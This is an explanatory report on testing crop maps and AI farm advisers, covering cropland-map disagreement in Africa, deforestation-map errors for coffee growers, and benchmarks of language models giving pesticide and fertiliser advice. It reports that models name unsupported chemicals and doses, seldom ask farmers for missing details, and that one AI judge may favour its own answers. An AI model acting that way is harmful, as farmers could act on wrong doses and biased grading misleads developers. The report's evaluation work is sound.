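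The table gives F1 scores for cropland, which combine the share of mapped cropland that is really cropland with the share of real cropland that is mapped. The average also includes a majority vote of the 11 maps. The last two columns cover every pixel in the country.

| Country | Points checked (cropland) | Worst and best map, F1 | Average F1 | All 11 maps agree | Maps split 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
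| Kenya | 573 (36) | 0.29, 0.75 | 0.56 | 60.6% | 5.0% |
| Malawi | 154 (31) | 0.23, 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.8% | 17.5% |
| Mali | 447 (10) | 0.00, 0.46 | 0.21 | 69.9% | 2.9% |
| Rwanda | 107 (43) | 0.42, 0.85 | 0.71 | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| Tanzania | 1,201 (431) | 0.29, 0.77 | 0.62 | 44.4% | 9.0% |
| Togo | 182 (51) | 0.20, 0.79 | 0.58 | 23.8% | 17.0% |
| Uganda | 233 (26) | 0.31, 0.57 | 0.44 | 29.1% | 11.6% |
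| Zambia | 489 (20) | 0.20, 0.75 | 0.58 | 49.5% | 4.4% |

The maps agree most in Mali, where they are least accurate, because most of the country is obviously not farmland. In every country, the 11 maps unanimously identify less than 0.5% of the land as cropland. This low figure partly reflects how strict the test is, since one poor map is enough to prevent unanimity. If 11 maps each found 80% of the cropland and made their mistakes independently, they would all agree on only 9% of it. Land where the maps split evenly is better evidence of real uncertainty. On about a quarter of Rwanda's land, a user who picked one of these maps at random would have a roughly 50% chance of picking one that shows cropland there.

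The best map also changes from country to country. Esri's map had the highest score of the 11 in Zambia but scored zero in Mali, where it marked none of the reference points as cropland. Its overall accuracy in Mali was still about 97%, because only 10 of the 447 points were cropland. The typical mistake varies too. The average map missed about half of Tanzania's cropland but was usually right about the land it marked. In Uganda, more than 60% of the land it marked as cropland was something else.

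Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of cropland. The GFSAD map counts fallow fields and coffee or tea plantations as cropland, while the European Space Agency's WorldCover map puts woody perennial crops under trees or shrubs. Kerner and colleagues counted a point as cropland only if someone had visibly sown, grown or harvested a crop there within 12 months. A map that includes fallow land scores lower under that rule, even if it is correct by its own definition.

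Labels for individual crops have similar problems. Lisaius and colleagues found the same crop under both "bissap" and "hibiscus" when they prepared the Senegalese survey data, which they describe as one of the best publicly available datasets. Koo reports that about half of CGIAR's soybean breeding records initially did not match across systems because teams had written variety names differently.

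The choice of map affects food-security monitoring. Analysts use a cropland map to pick out the farmed pixels, then compare their greenness with a normal year's. Kerner and colleagues repeated this with each map, and in Malawi, Tanzania, Rwanda and Zambia one old, coarse map made crops look much healthier than the others. Kenya had some of the widest differences in results between maps, although its maps agreed on more of the land than those of most other countries.

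Combining the maps by majority vote gave an average F1 of 0.65, the same as the two best single maps. A vote corrects errors only when the maps' errors are independent, and one of the 11 maps was itself built from three of the others.

The scores are imprecise for most of these countries. Mali has only ten cropland points, too few to rank 11 maps of the country, and even in Kenya the standard error of the best map's F1 score was 0.19. Only Tanzania has enough cropland points for a reasonably reliable comparison. Kerner and colleagues also report 740 cropland points overall, but their country figures add up to 648.

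Newer maps still differ. *Cropland Mapping using Geospatial Embeddings* (2025) visually compared maps of one location in southern Togo and found that a map based on AlphaEarth marked too much cropland among shrubs and trees, while one based on Presto handled the trees better. A visual comparison of one location is weak evidence about which map is better overall.

Kerner and colleagues asked others to use their points only for an independent check of a finished map. The AlphaEarth test on African cropland used 400 of them for training. This is a fair way to compare different inputs, but the results aren't comparable with the table above, and a map trained on those 400 points would need new points for an independent check. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) used separate data to check a model trained on a US government crop map. People labelled a block of southern Maine from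 images without seeing the government map, so the check could reveal errors that the model had copied from it.

### Coffee that looks like forest

Farmers can lose buyers because of map errors. The European Union's deforestation regulation (EUDR) requires importers of coffee and six other commodities to show that the goods do not come from forest cleared after 31 December 2020. According to Mercer (2026), in *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*, the rules are due to apply to large and medium-sized firms from 30 December 2026 and to most smaller ones from 30 June 2027. The earlier date may also affect small growers abroad, because large European buyers can ask them for records.

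Companies often consult a map to judge whether a plot was forest in 2020. In Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025), the researcher Lippe explains that farmers often grow coffee under shade trees, so traditional coffee plots look like forest from above. His team's first results from Mexico suggest that the available maps are not good enough for compliance.

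Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, measured errors in the European Commission's map of forest in 2020. The first version misclassified 43% of their tree-crop reference samples, and the second version 10%. The improvement mostly helped large growers. Between the two versions, the area that Jiang and colleagues mapped as tree crops but the Commission mapped as forest fell by about half in Brazil and Chile but by only 12% in Colombia. There, the new version generally gets large oil palm plantations right but still often labels small, shaded coffee plots as forest.

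Ordinary farm work can trigger a false deforestation alarm. Suppose a family has grown coffee under shade trees since the 1990s, and the 2020 map labels the plot as forest. In 2025 they cut back the old trees and replant. A satellite system detects the loss of tree cover on land marked as forest and reports deforestation. Jiang and colleagues looked at old high-resolution images of places where tree crops overlapped with recorded forest loss between 2000 and 2020. Only 36% of the sampled points were forest converted to tree crops, and 35% were replanting or other work on existing plantations, typically smallholders' plots.

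They estimate that 17% of the land their own map marks as tree crops is something else, so part of the disputed area may really be forest. The fall from 43% to 10% also needs a second check, because a test on tree crops can't show how much real forest the new version misses. A map that labelled nothing as forest would never cause a coffee grower to be wrongly accused of deforestation, but it would be useless for finding real cases.

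Audits in Africa have found similar problems. *Avoiding access inequity due to classification errors* checked five global maps against coffee plots in Ethiopia and Tanzania and found that the maps often classified coffee as forest in some areas, particularly where it grew in shade. ConfectioneryNews' *Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa maps more accurate than global datasets* (2025) reports that the two countries' national cocoa maps were more accurate than widely used global ones.

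The regulation requires the location of each plot and does not let a company rely on maps alone, so a wrongly labelled grower can offer other evidence. But in Fresh Cup's *Faulty Maps May Hurt Farmers*, Louis Reymondin, a data scientist at the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, expects buyers to avoid areas the maps wrongly show as high-risk. The Alliance is publishing checked locations that map-makers can use, beginning with about 100,000 in Ghana and Vietnam. With the deadline weeks away, FoodNavigator's *Will the EUDR block smallholder farms from Europe?* (2026) reports that most people still believe smallholders will lose access to the European market, especially those in Asia.

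### Who is missing

Remeasuring the farms in a dataset cannot reveal which farms are missing from it. The CGIAR phone survey that Koo describes missed remote households too poor to own a phone, though the answers it collected may all have been accurate. Suppose a remote area has 100 households, 10 with phones, and that 6 of those 10 use improved seed, compared with 9 of the other 90. A phone survey would put the rate at 60%, but the true rate is 15%. Calling the 10 households back, or visiting their fields, would only confirm the 60%. An audit can detect the missing households by comparing the sample with the population, in this case by finding out how many households own a phone.

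Global datasets have the same gap. Koo points out that Africa is clearly under-represented among the 285,288 locations used to pretrain OlmoEarth, a foundation model for satellite images. Butsko and colleagues describe WorldCereal's labels as very unevenly distributed geographically. The labels also ended in 2021, although the project was using them to make maps for 2024 and 2025.

Audits can leave people out too. When Lobell and colleagues fitted their satellite models in Uganda, they used only plots of at least 0.1 hectares where maize grew alone. Nearly half of the plots in the survey were smaller than that, and 73% had other crops among the maize. The World Bank blog notes that women and poorer farmers more often manage small plots, so the published accuracy describes them least well. (Women are also under-represented in the records of many advisory services.)

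### The ceiling on a score

On those larger, maize-only plots, Lobell and colleagues measured how much noisy reference data lower a model's score. A satellite model fitted to the crop cuts had an R² of 0.26 against the crop cuts and 0.54 against whole-plot harvests. The second score was almost as high as the 0.55 of a model fitted to the whole-plot harvests.

The crop cuts explained 47% of the variation in whole-plot yields on these plots, so the formula for noisy labels predicts a score of 0.25 (47% of 0.54), which almost exactly matches the lower score. A developer testing only against crop cuts could not expect a score much above 0.47 on these plots, however good the model. The models' scores are probably slightly too high because they come from the plots used to fit the models.

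An audit can also catch errors that don't show up in R² when it measures only correlation. Lobell and colleagues built another model from simulated crop growth, without any yield measurements from the field. Its R² against whole-plot harvests was also 0.54, but it overestimated yields by about a tonne per hectare on plots where the average was well under a tonne. The model could rank plots by yield, but an official who used it to estimate the district's total harvest would get a figure that was far too high.

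Whole-plot harvests, the better measurement, also have errors. The teams weighed them only in the villages, whereas they dried the crop cuts further and weighed them again in Kampala. On plots with cassava or beans among the maize, even a perfect measurement of the maize leaves out much of what the farmer grew, so a plot with a low maize yield may still feed the family well.

The reference labels for cropland maps come from human judgement. Kerner and colleagues discarded every point on which their labellers disagreed, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably removes the hardest places, such as tiny plots and half-fallow land. The maps' true scores could therefore be lower than those in the table, and someone would have to visit the discarded points to find out.

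## Question-and-answer tests of AI farm advisers

Anyone who tests an AI farm adviser has to decide first what a right answer contains. A surveyor can check a crop map by visiting the field, where there is usually one right answer, but a farmer who asks how to control aphids could get several different replies that would all work. The best one depends on the crop, the season and what the local shop sells. Recent tests have defined a right answer in different ways, and their results differ widely. In one, agronomists rated every model very highly. In another, common models gave about a quarter of the advice that experts thought a farmer needed.

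### How testers build and score a test

Some teams start from official manuals. They keep a passage as the reference answer and use a language model to write questions that the passage answers. This produces thousands of questions with little effort, mostly in the manual's terms. Other teams collect questions that farmers have sent and ask agronomists to write or correct the answers. This takes much longer, but the questions are realistic, so they are often short and vague and don't name the crop.

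The choice of scoring method matters at least as much. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, give an example of a good answer on aphids in mustard. It contains roughly four facts:

- Spray the insecticide dimethoate (30% EC) at 2 ml per litre of water.
- Do this once there are more than 50 aphids per plant.
- Spray in the evening, to spare pollinators.
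- If the attack is mild, use neem oil at 5 ml per litre instead.

Suppose a model tells a farmer to use neem oil while the attack is mild, spray in the evening to protect bees, and ask an extension officer about an insecticide if the attack gets worse. The four common scoring methods would treat this reply very differently.

| Method | How it works | Result for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The chemical, dose and unit must equal those in the reference answer | Fails, because it gives no dose |
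| Word overlap | A program counts the words that the reply and the reference share | Low |
| Single facts | A model checks each fact in the reference separately | One fact in four, or 25% |
| Rating | An agronomist or another language model reads the reply and grades it | Probably high, because nothing in it is wrong |

The reply's mention of neem oil gets no credit under the single-facts method because it leaves out the dose. Singh and colleagues apply the same rule to fertiliser, where "apply urea after transplanting" does not match a fact that specifies the amount and the day.

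### Pesticide advice in Bengali

In *KrishokChat*, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) built a test of nearly 86,000 questions from 284 official publications on farming in Bangladesh. They divided the publications into 2,946 passages and took the factual answers word for word from the passages and the tables. They then varied the wording of the questions across six Bengali dialects and several kinds of asker, without changing any chemical name or dose. The questions are less varied than their number suggests, because the 11,224 about treatments are versions of only 1,440 items.

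The researchers put 346 treatment questions to five general models and to KrishokChat-4B, a small model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on their own collection. Each system answered each question once from memory and once with the passage containing the answer. A reply was correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched. The "unsupported" columns give the share of replies that named chemicals or doses absent from the source.

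| System | Correct, from memory | Unsupported, from memory | Correct, with passage | Unsupported, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 43.6% | 15.9% | 51.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 38.7% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 4.1% |
| KrishokChat-4B | 35.6% | 9.0% | 35.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 9.5% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.3% | 2.0% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 5.5% |

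Gemini was right most often when answering from memory, but it also named unsupported chemicals most often. Llama and Qwen seldom named them because they seldom recommended any treatment. When Llama and Qwen were given the passage, they answered more questions and named unsupported chemicals at a higher rate.

Even when given the right passage, every system named unsupported chemicals in 4.05% to 7.00% of its replies. At 5%, a service answering 10,000 such questions would do this 500 times. Real services sometimes retrieve the wrong document, so these rates are close to a best case. The ranking within that range means little, because five of the systems each named unsupported chemicals in only 14 to 21 replies, and GPT-OSS's percentages fit a smaller set of 243 questions, probably one version of each item.

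An unsupported chemical recommendation is not always harmful. In one of the published examples, a farmer asks what to spray on rice with blast disease. The manual recommends mancozeb at 2 g per litre, and the model recommends carbendazim at 5 g. Carbendazim is a real fungicide that another manual might well list, though perhaps not at that dose. An agronomist would have to check the unsupported replies against the pesticide register to find out how many would hurt someone.

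Exact match can also mark a reply wrong because of its format, for example when the reply gives the active ingredient and the manual gives the product name. The clearest sign of this came when Reza and colleagues trained their own model on the same data a second time. Its exact-match score from memory fell from 35.6% to zero, but it named the right chemicals about as well as before (0.41 against 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1). A developer who saw only the exact-match score would conclude that the model had forgotten everything.

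### Real questions and unsafe ones

Questions that a model writes from a manual may not resemble what farmers ask, so Reza and colleagues also collected 1,000 real questions. They got some by interviewing farmers in two districts about what problem they would take to an extension officer that day, and the rest from Facebook groups and a farmers' web portal. The systems answered 350 of these from memory alone, and the researchers scored the answers by word overlap.

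The fine-tuned model scored 0.31 on general questions written from the manuals, against Gemini's 0.10, but only 0.12 on the farmers' questions, against Gemini's 0.22. It gave numbers that the reference did not support in 41% of its replies, the highest rate of the six models. Its training questions came from the same process as the test questions written from the manuals, so that test had much the same weakness as a random split. The team kept every version of an item on one side of the split, which stops a model from memorising answers but doesn't make the questions sound like a farmer's.

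The method partly explains the low scores, because the reference is a raw passage from a manual and a short reply can't share many words with a long passage. If the passage has 100 words and a correct reply uses 20 of them and no others, the overlap score is only 0.33. GPT-OSS scored 0.0002 on the farmers' questions but 0.11 on the general ones, which looks more like a fault in its output than a lack of farming knowledge. The references are also less certain here, because one author chose the matching passage for each question. An extension officer checked 69 of these choices and agreed with them all, but none of the 69 came from Facebook or the portal.

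Some questions should not get a direct answer. If a farmer says only that the leaves are yellow, the test's rules require the adviser to ask which crop she is growing. If she asks for a pesticide for an unidentified pest, the adviser should decline until someone has identified the pest. GPT-OSS did best on the 323 cases of this kind, following the rules in 23.8% of them. Llama followed them in 2.8%, and the fine-tuned model in one case.

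Reza and colleagues suggest that training on examples that always contain an answer teaches a model always to answer. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because they did not report how the model behaved on these cases before fine-tuning, and the other systems are different models. Still, the model succeeded in only one of 323 cases, which is a good reason not to let farmers use it unsupervised, and the team released it for research only. They propose further training on examples of refusing and of asking back, but have not tried it.

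### Counting the facts in an answer

Singh and colleagues at Digital Green, a non-profit that runs the chat adviser FarmerChat, score model answers fact by fact. Reviewers with five to ten years of field experience corrected model answers to 11,966 questions about farming in Bihar. A series of prompts then split the corrected answers into 110,723 facts, about nine per answer. Recall is the share of facts in the corrected answer that a model's answer also contains, and precision is the share of facts in the model's answer that match one in the corrected answer.

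The team fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on about 9,600 of these items and tested it on 1,197 others. Recall rose from 26.2% to 50.3%, so a typical answer contained four or five of the nine facts instead of two or three. Precision fell from 64.3% to 53.3%.

Singh and colleagues accept this tradeoff because they think leaving out a dose or precaution is riskier than adding something marginal. That holds if the additions are harmless, but a sound extra tip and a wrong dose lower precision in the same way. The team therefore checked answers to 200 pesticide questions for contradictions with the experts' facts. They found about three in the fine-tuned model's answers and about six in the untuned models' answers, which is too few to show a difference.

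The test and training questions came from the same state and had the same reviewers, so part of the gain could come from the model learning what these reviewers like to include. In a blind comparison of the two versions, four agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answers in 203 of 308 cases (66%), which suggests that this doesn't explain the whole gain. The agronomists could not call a tie, which may have widened the margin.

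But general-purpose measures of factual accuracy fell after the fine-tuning. FActScore, which checks statements against Wikipedia, fell from 0.72 to 0.68, and RAGAS, which checks them against retrieved documents, fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Singh and colleagues point out that Wikipedia has little information on fertiliser doses in Bihar. A simpler reason is that both tools mostly measure whether the statements in an answer are supported, and the team's own precision score, which also measures this, fell too. The fine-tuned model improved in how much of the necessary advice its answers contained, which neither tool measures, so a developer who relied on them would have rejected the better model.

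The average also conceals weak topics. The figures here are F1 scores, which combine recall and precision.

| Crop or topic | Average F1 of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Maize | 58.5% |
| Rice | 54.5% |
| Wheat | 52.1% |
| Vegetables | 47.1% |
| Irrigation | 61.1% |
| Harvest timing | 44.6% |
| Harvest timing for vegetables | 22.7% |

Vegetables include many different crops, each with few training examples. The right time to harvest depends on the variety, the weather and the market, and no fixed list of facts can cover all of that. The scores for each combination of crop and topic are rough, because the 211 questions are spread over 19 combinations.

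### Better examples or more of them

Expert-checked answers are expensive, so Digital Green also generated some from its own documents, transcripts of farming videos, web searches and answers that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote outright. It filtered the resulting facts for quality. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini on increasingly large mixtures of checked and generated answers.

| Training items | Recall | Precision | F1 |
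|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| 12,000, all expert-checked | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| 42,000, mixed | 39.3% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| 62,000, mixed | 23.6% | 54.9% | 33.0% |
| 130,000, mixed | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |

Fine-tuning on 62,000 mixed items made the model worse than no fine-tuning. With 130,000 items it recovered, but its F1 was less than one point higher than with the checked set, which was a tenth of the size. The team hypothesizes that a moderate amount of generated data pulls the model away from the experts' way of answering, while a very large amount lets it learn the common patterns despite the noise.

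The table doesn't prove this, because it has only one result for each mixture, and an unlucky training run or a bad batch of generated answers could also explain the dip. The benefit of more data also seems to depend on the model. GPT-4o, the larger model, had an F1 of 51.7% when trained on the 12,000 checked items and 56.7% when trained on the 130,000 mixed ones. Llama 3 8B barely learned from the checked set, with recall rising only from 13.4% to 15.1%.

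According to Collis and colleagues, Digital Green is aiming for 10,000 to 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, which it expects to give basic quality for the main crops, and 50,000 to 100,000 to cover more themes and languages. The dip at 42,000 and 62,000 suggests that generated pairs are a poor way to reach these targets. If a generated answer gives the wrong dose for Bihar, a thousand more from the same source will probably repeat the error.

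### The test that every model passed

The AIEP partners, who built the five advisers in Kenya and Bihar, wrote their own test. Agronomists chose some of the questions themselves and took others from 28,896 that farmers had asked the five services. The test has 114 questions in English, each with a reference answer, and remains private so that developers cannot train on it.

Agronomists graded the answers of several language models for correctness, completeness, relevance, practical usefulness and clarity. They rated all the models very highly, and the differences between models were not statistically significant.

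The high marks and the 26% recall conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of grading. An agronomist who reads the neem oil reply sees sensible advice with no errors, while a program that checks it against the list of four facts marks three as missing. The AIEP graders did mark completeness, but a reader without a checklist notices a wrong dose more easily than a missing one. Digital Green's recall measure may also be too harsh, since a good adviser doesn't need to say nine things in every reply.

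Collis and colleagues found it hard to write a worthwhile question with one right answer, because the answer often depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied, and which inputs she can buy and afford. When a question omits these details, the best possible reply is careful and general, and several models can give one. A test that takes its reference answer from a single manual marks the same reply wrong because it doesn't contain that manual's dose. Whether the reply is marked right or wrong, the score doesn't show how the model would do with the details of a particular farm.

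The tests also differed in language, with the AIEP questions in English and the Bangladeshi ones in Bengali. In a phone service, speech recognition and translation errors add to the model's own.

The set is also too small to distinguish between good models. If one model answers 90% of 114 questions acceptably and another 85%, the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the test would usually not detect the difference. Graders who give nearly every answer top marks add to the problem, because a better model then has little room to score higher. The finding that the models were equal is therefore weak, though it is fairly well established that their answers read well to agronomists.

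### Retrieval that prefers local documents

One response to missing context is to retrieve documents from the farmer's own area. An ordinary retrieval system ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, built one for North Carolina that also counts distance:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × 1 / (1 + distance)

The distance is measured on a normalised scale from the user to the region the document was written for, and α sets how much it counts. Fanuel and colleagues give 0.5 as an example value of α. With that value, a North Carolina bulletin with a similarity of 0.80 and a distance of 0 scores 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90. A bulletin from elsewhere with a similarity of 0.90 and a distance of 1 scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the local bulletin ranks higher although its text matches the question less well.

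On 160 questions, the system had a word-overlap F1 of 0.82, against 0.70 for GPT-4 Turbo without documents. The system's own model scored 0.67 with retrieval switched off and 0.62 with randomly chosen documents, so relevant documents raised its score and irrelevant ones lowered it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of region, because Fanuel and colleagues report no run with ordinary retrieval over the same documents, without the distance term.

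Their printed examples do little to show that region matters. Both systems give a soil pH of 6.0 to 6.5 for maize and recommend treating soybeans when insects have eaten 15% to 20% of the leaf area. The regional system mostly adds the words "North Carolina" or "the Southeast". A stricter test would ask the same question about two places where the right answers differ. Rice pests would be a good subject, since Singh and colleagues report that recommendations for Bihar and western Kenya differ substantially because the pests and pesticide rules differ.

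Distance is also a crude measure of how similar growing conditions are. A planting guide for the highlands of Embu County would count as local to a bean farmer in its lowlands. Matching on altitude and rainfall would probably work better, where they are recorded for each document.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, tried a stricter approach to local rules in Ghana. Their system turns a question about a pest into a search of a pesticide database, drafts a reply, and checks the draft for registered ingredients, dose limits and the crop's growth stage. An extension officer reviews new replies before the farmer gets them. The system stores approved replies and reuses them only for the same crop, pest and growth stage. In 1,240 simulated cases, 94% of its replies met every rule and about 74 broke at least one. Real cases are likely to be less tidy, since farmers may misname the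 pest or not know the growth stage.

### Language models as examiners

Agronomists are scarce, so most of these teams also used a language model to grade answers. How well this works has varied widely.

The Bengali test produced the worst result. Reza and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini grade replies from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. Gemini's replies from memory averaged 4.96 for helpfulness and 5.00 for safety, but an automatic check rated 0.28% of them factual. When Gemini had the right passage, the factual share rose to 13.4% and the helpfulness grade fell to 4.70. The automatic check is probably much too strict, but its score at least moved in the right direction. Reza and colleagues had not compared GPT-4o Mini with human graders, and they treat its grades only as a rough signal.

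Collis and colleagues compared a model judge's grades with those of agronomists. The model's average grades were close to the agronomists', and sometimes slightly lower. On individual answers, the two sets of grades had only a low to medium correlation, though measures based on shared words did worse.

Two other teams report much better agreement between judges and experts. In Ghana, the judge's decisions matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with an agricultural expert on 40 consultations. The judge's and the expert's rankings of the answers had a correlation of 0.90, almost the same as the 0.92 between two experts.

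Some of the gap between these results may come from which answers were judged. Luo and colleagues picked their 40 cases from across the range of scores, and a judge can easily tell a terrible answer from an excellent one. The agronomists in the AIEP test thought nearly every answer was good, so most of the variation in their grades was probably noise, which no judge could predict. Random error in crop cuts limits a yield model's score in the same way. A model judge may therefore be good enough to weed out bad systems but unable to choose between two good ones, which is the task most developers have.

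AI judges also differ in how highly they score the same answers. Luo and colleagues had three models grade one set of replies out of 4 and got averages of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.67. When Qwen3-VL-8B replaced GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o's answers gained 0.15 points and Qwen's own gained 0.30. The researchers attributed the gains to Qwen being a more lenient judge in general, but a mild preference for its own answers would produce the same result. Scores from studies with different judges are not comparable, and each study should use the same judge throughout.

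### What newer models have changed

Most of the models in these tests are old or small. Digital Green's strongest untuned model, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, had an F1 of 48.2%, not far below the 51.8% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini. Switching to a better general model may therefore help about as much as a year of collecting checked answers.

In AgriGym, a more recent comparison, Luo and colleagues tested ten models on about 8,200 consultations in which an expert had answered a question sent with photographs. The models could enlarge the photographs, search a knowledge base and look up treatments, and a judge scored their final answers against the expert's on a scale from 0 to 4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model from 2026, scored 2.63, compared with 1.70 for GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and 1.72 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small, free model that anyone can download and run.

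Scores also depend on how a model searches. A smaller Qwen model scored 1.27 with no documents and 1.31 with the five best-matching entries pasted into its prompt. When it could search, read the results and search again, it scored 1.57. Adding all the other tools lowered its score to 1.44, perhaps because a small model wastes some of its five permitted steps on them.

Tools help stronger models much more than weaker ones. *AgroTools* (Ye, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as identifying a pest, counting fruit, measuring apples and comparing two satellite images of the same farmland. An adviser that works with photographs needs these skills, although the tasks are not farmers' questions. The table gives scores out of 100, without and with tools.

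| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5 | 62.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 13.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 | 25.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 13.9 | 1.9 |

GPT-5.4 more than doubled its score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little, and Ye and colleagues found that it almost never retried a failed tool call. The small Janus model got worse, probably because of the long tool instructions. Even GPT-5.4 scored only 29 on spotting changes between two images, a task where models often passed the wrong settings to the tool.

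None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which are probably better still at finding and using documents. Better search cannot supply what only the farmer knows, such as what she planted last year or how much urea is already on the field. The models in AgriGym could search and zoom in freely but could not ask the farmer questions. The Bengali test measured whether models ask for missing details, and the best one did so in 21% of the cases that called for it.

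## Services in use: query logs, farmer surveys and reported failures

Once a service is live, farmers ask it whatever they like and may act on the reply the same day. Hardly anyone scores those replies, and the public evidence comes from user surveys, message logs and news reports of advice that went badly wrong.

### What 800 users thought

Collis and colleagues report a survey by the research firm 60 Decibels of more than 800 smallholders, 38% of them women, about the five AIEP advisers in Kenya and Bihar. The main result is a net promoter score of 60. Farmers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to recommend the service, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. A score of 60 means that between 60% and 80% of farmers answered 9 or 10. The firm's benchmarks for digital farm services are 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya.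 Women gave the AIEP services higher scores than men did.

Other answers were less positive. A third of the farmers did not find the information easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling had more trouble. Those who would not recommend a service mostly complained that its information was incomplete or irrelevant. Among farmers who had not applied the advice, half said they couldn't get the inputs or couldn't afford to act. An accuracy test would still rate a recommendation as correct if the local shop didn't stock the product.

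About 30% of respondents also had a degree, a polytechnic qualification or other higher education, far more than smallholders in general, so the true share who struggle is probably higher than a third. If 20% of the highly educated farmers and 39% of the others found the information hard, the overall figure would be 33%. The same rates would give 38% in a district where only 5% of farmers have higher education.

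Farmers' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the advice was correct. A farmer can tell at once whether the service replied in her language and dealt with her question, but she usually can't tell whether a recommended dose was right until harvest, and sometimes not even then. A confident wrong answer may please her more than a correct one that tells her to wait or to show the plant to an extension officer.

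A service can keep a high net promoter score despite rare but serious errors. Suppose that 2% of answers are seriously wrong and each farmer asks ten questions. About 82% of farmers will never get a seriously wrong answer, and all of them could honestly give the service a 10. Even if the other 18% all noticed the errors and gave it a zero, the score would still be above 60, although 800 farmers would have received about 160 seriously wrong answers in total.

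Collis and colleagues call the survey encouraging but preliminary, and some of the partners are preparing studies of the effect on yields.

### Five years of messages to iShamba

Query logs record farmers' own words, so they help show what an AI adviser will have to handle. iShamba, a Kenyan advice service that grew out of the television programme *Shamba Shape Up*, has enrolled hundreds of thousands of subscribers. Farmers send questions by SMS or WhatsApp, and human specialists in crops and livestock reply. The service plans to add an AI assistant. To prepare for it, Ng’ang’a, Grossi and Wanjau (2025), in *Advancing Gender Equity in Digital Agro-Advisory Through Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, audited the text messages that women sent between 2020 and 2025.

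Few women use the service. The audit cites an earlier study in which women were 15% of participants. The audit also leaves out voice calls, because the assistant will mainly handle text, so it probably misses many women who find writing difficult.

iShamba's staff referred 29.9% of the women's questions elsewhere, for example to the nearest vet. Ng’ang’a and colleagues describe this as a gendered pattern, but the dataset contains only women's messages. The rate for men could be 20% or 40%, so the figure doesn't show that women get worse service.

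A referral can also be the right answer. Many of the referred questions were about sick animals, crop diseases or soil tests, which require someone to be there in person. In other cases the message was unclear, or the staff had no suitable product to suggest. The audit lists these reasons without counting them, so it is unclear how many referrals better information would have prevented. An AI assistant could cut referrals to zero by answering every question, and its log would look better than the human staff's, but some farmers would treat their animals for the wrong disease.

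About 60% of the messages were mainly in English, 30% were in Swahili or a mix that included it, and 10% were in local languages or Sheng, a Kenyan slang. These shares are approximate because the researchers sorted the messages with lists of common English and Swahili words and checked only a sample by hand.

Cleaning the log removed much of this variety:

| Stage of cleaning | Messages left |
|---|---|
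| Raw log | 9,000 |
| Exact repeats removed | 4,450 |
| One-word messages and non-English content removed | 2,792 |

The last step discards 37% of the distinct messages, including many that software would find hardest to answer. Ng’ang’a and colleagues evidently kept some of them for other parts of the analysis, since they report on language and length. But a developer who trained or tested an assistant on the 2,792 would be preparing it for a population of farmers who write in English. (The counts are also a little shaky. Removing exact repeats halved the log, yet the findings put exact repeats at 35.5% of messages, perhaps because the two figures start from different sets.)

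A quarter of the messages contained two words or fewer, such as "Tomato blight" or "Market price?" Some farmers probably keep messages short to save on SMS charges, and others find writing hard. iShamba's staff often respond by asking what the farmer wants to know, which the models in the Bengali test rarely did. New users sent shorter messages than established ones, and messages in Swahili or Sheng were shorter than those in English. If an assistant guesses at the meaning of short messages, most of its bad guesses will affect these groups.

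Software can also misread local units. Many farmers measure in debes, a tin that holds about 20 kg of maize, or gorogoros, which hold about 2 kg. One farmer wrote that she had used three debes of fertiliser, which is about 60 kg if a debe of fertiliser weighs roughly as much as a debe of maize. Software that doesn't recognise the word might read this as 3 kg and tell her to apply a lot more. Farmers also gave prices without a unit, as in "I sold at 500", which could be the price of one bag or of the whole harvest. They often gave planting dates relative to the rains, which come at different times in different parts of Kenya.

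The county that sent the most messages sent roughly ten times as many as the one that sent the fewest. Central highland counties such as Kiambu, Nakuru and Nyeri were among the busiest, while dry northern counties such as Turkana and Marsabit sent very few. Some of this reflects where farmers live and where phones work. A county with 200,000 farming households and 500 messages uses the service at the same rate as one with 20,000 households and 50 messages. Ng’ang’a and colleagues think a real gap remains after allowing for population, because the service grew where the television programme was popular and where charities promoted it. A model trained on this log would have many examples of questions about highland maize and hardly any about camels.

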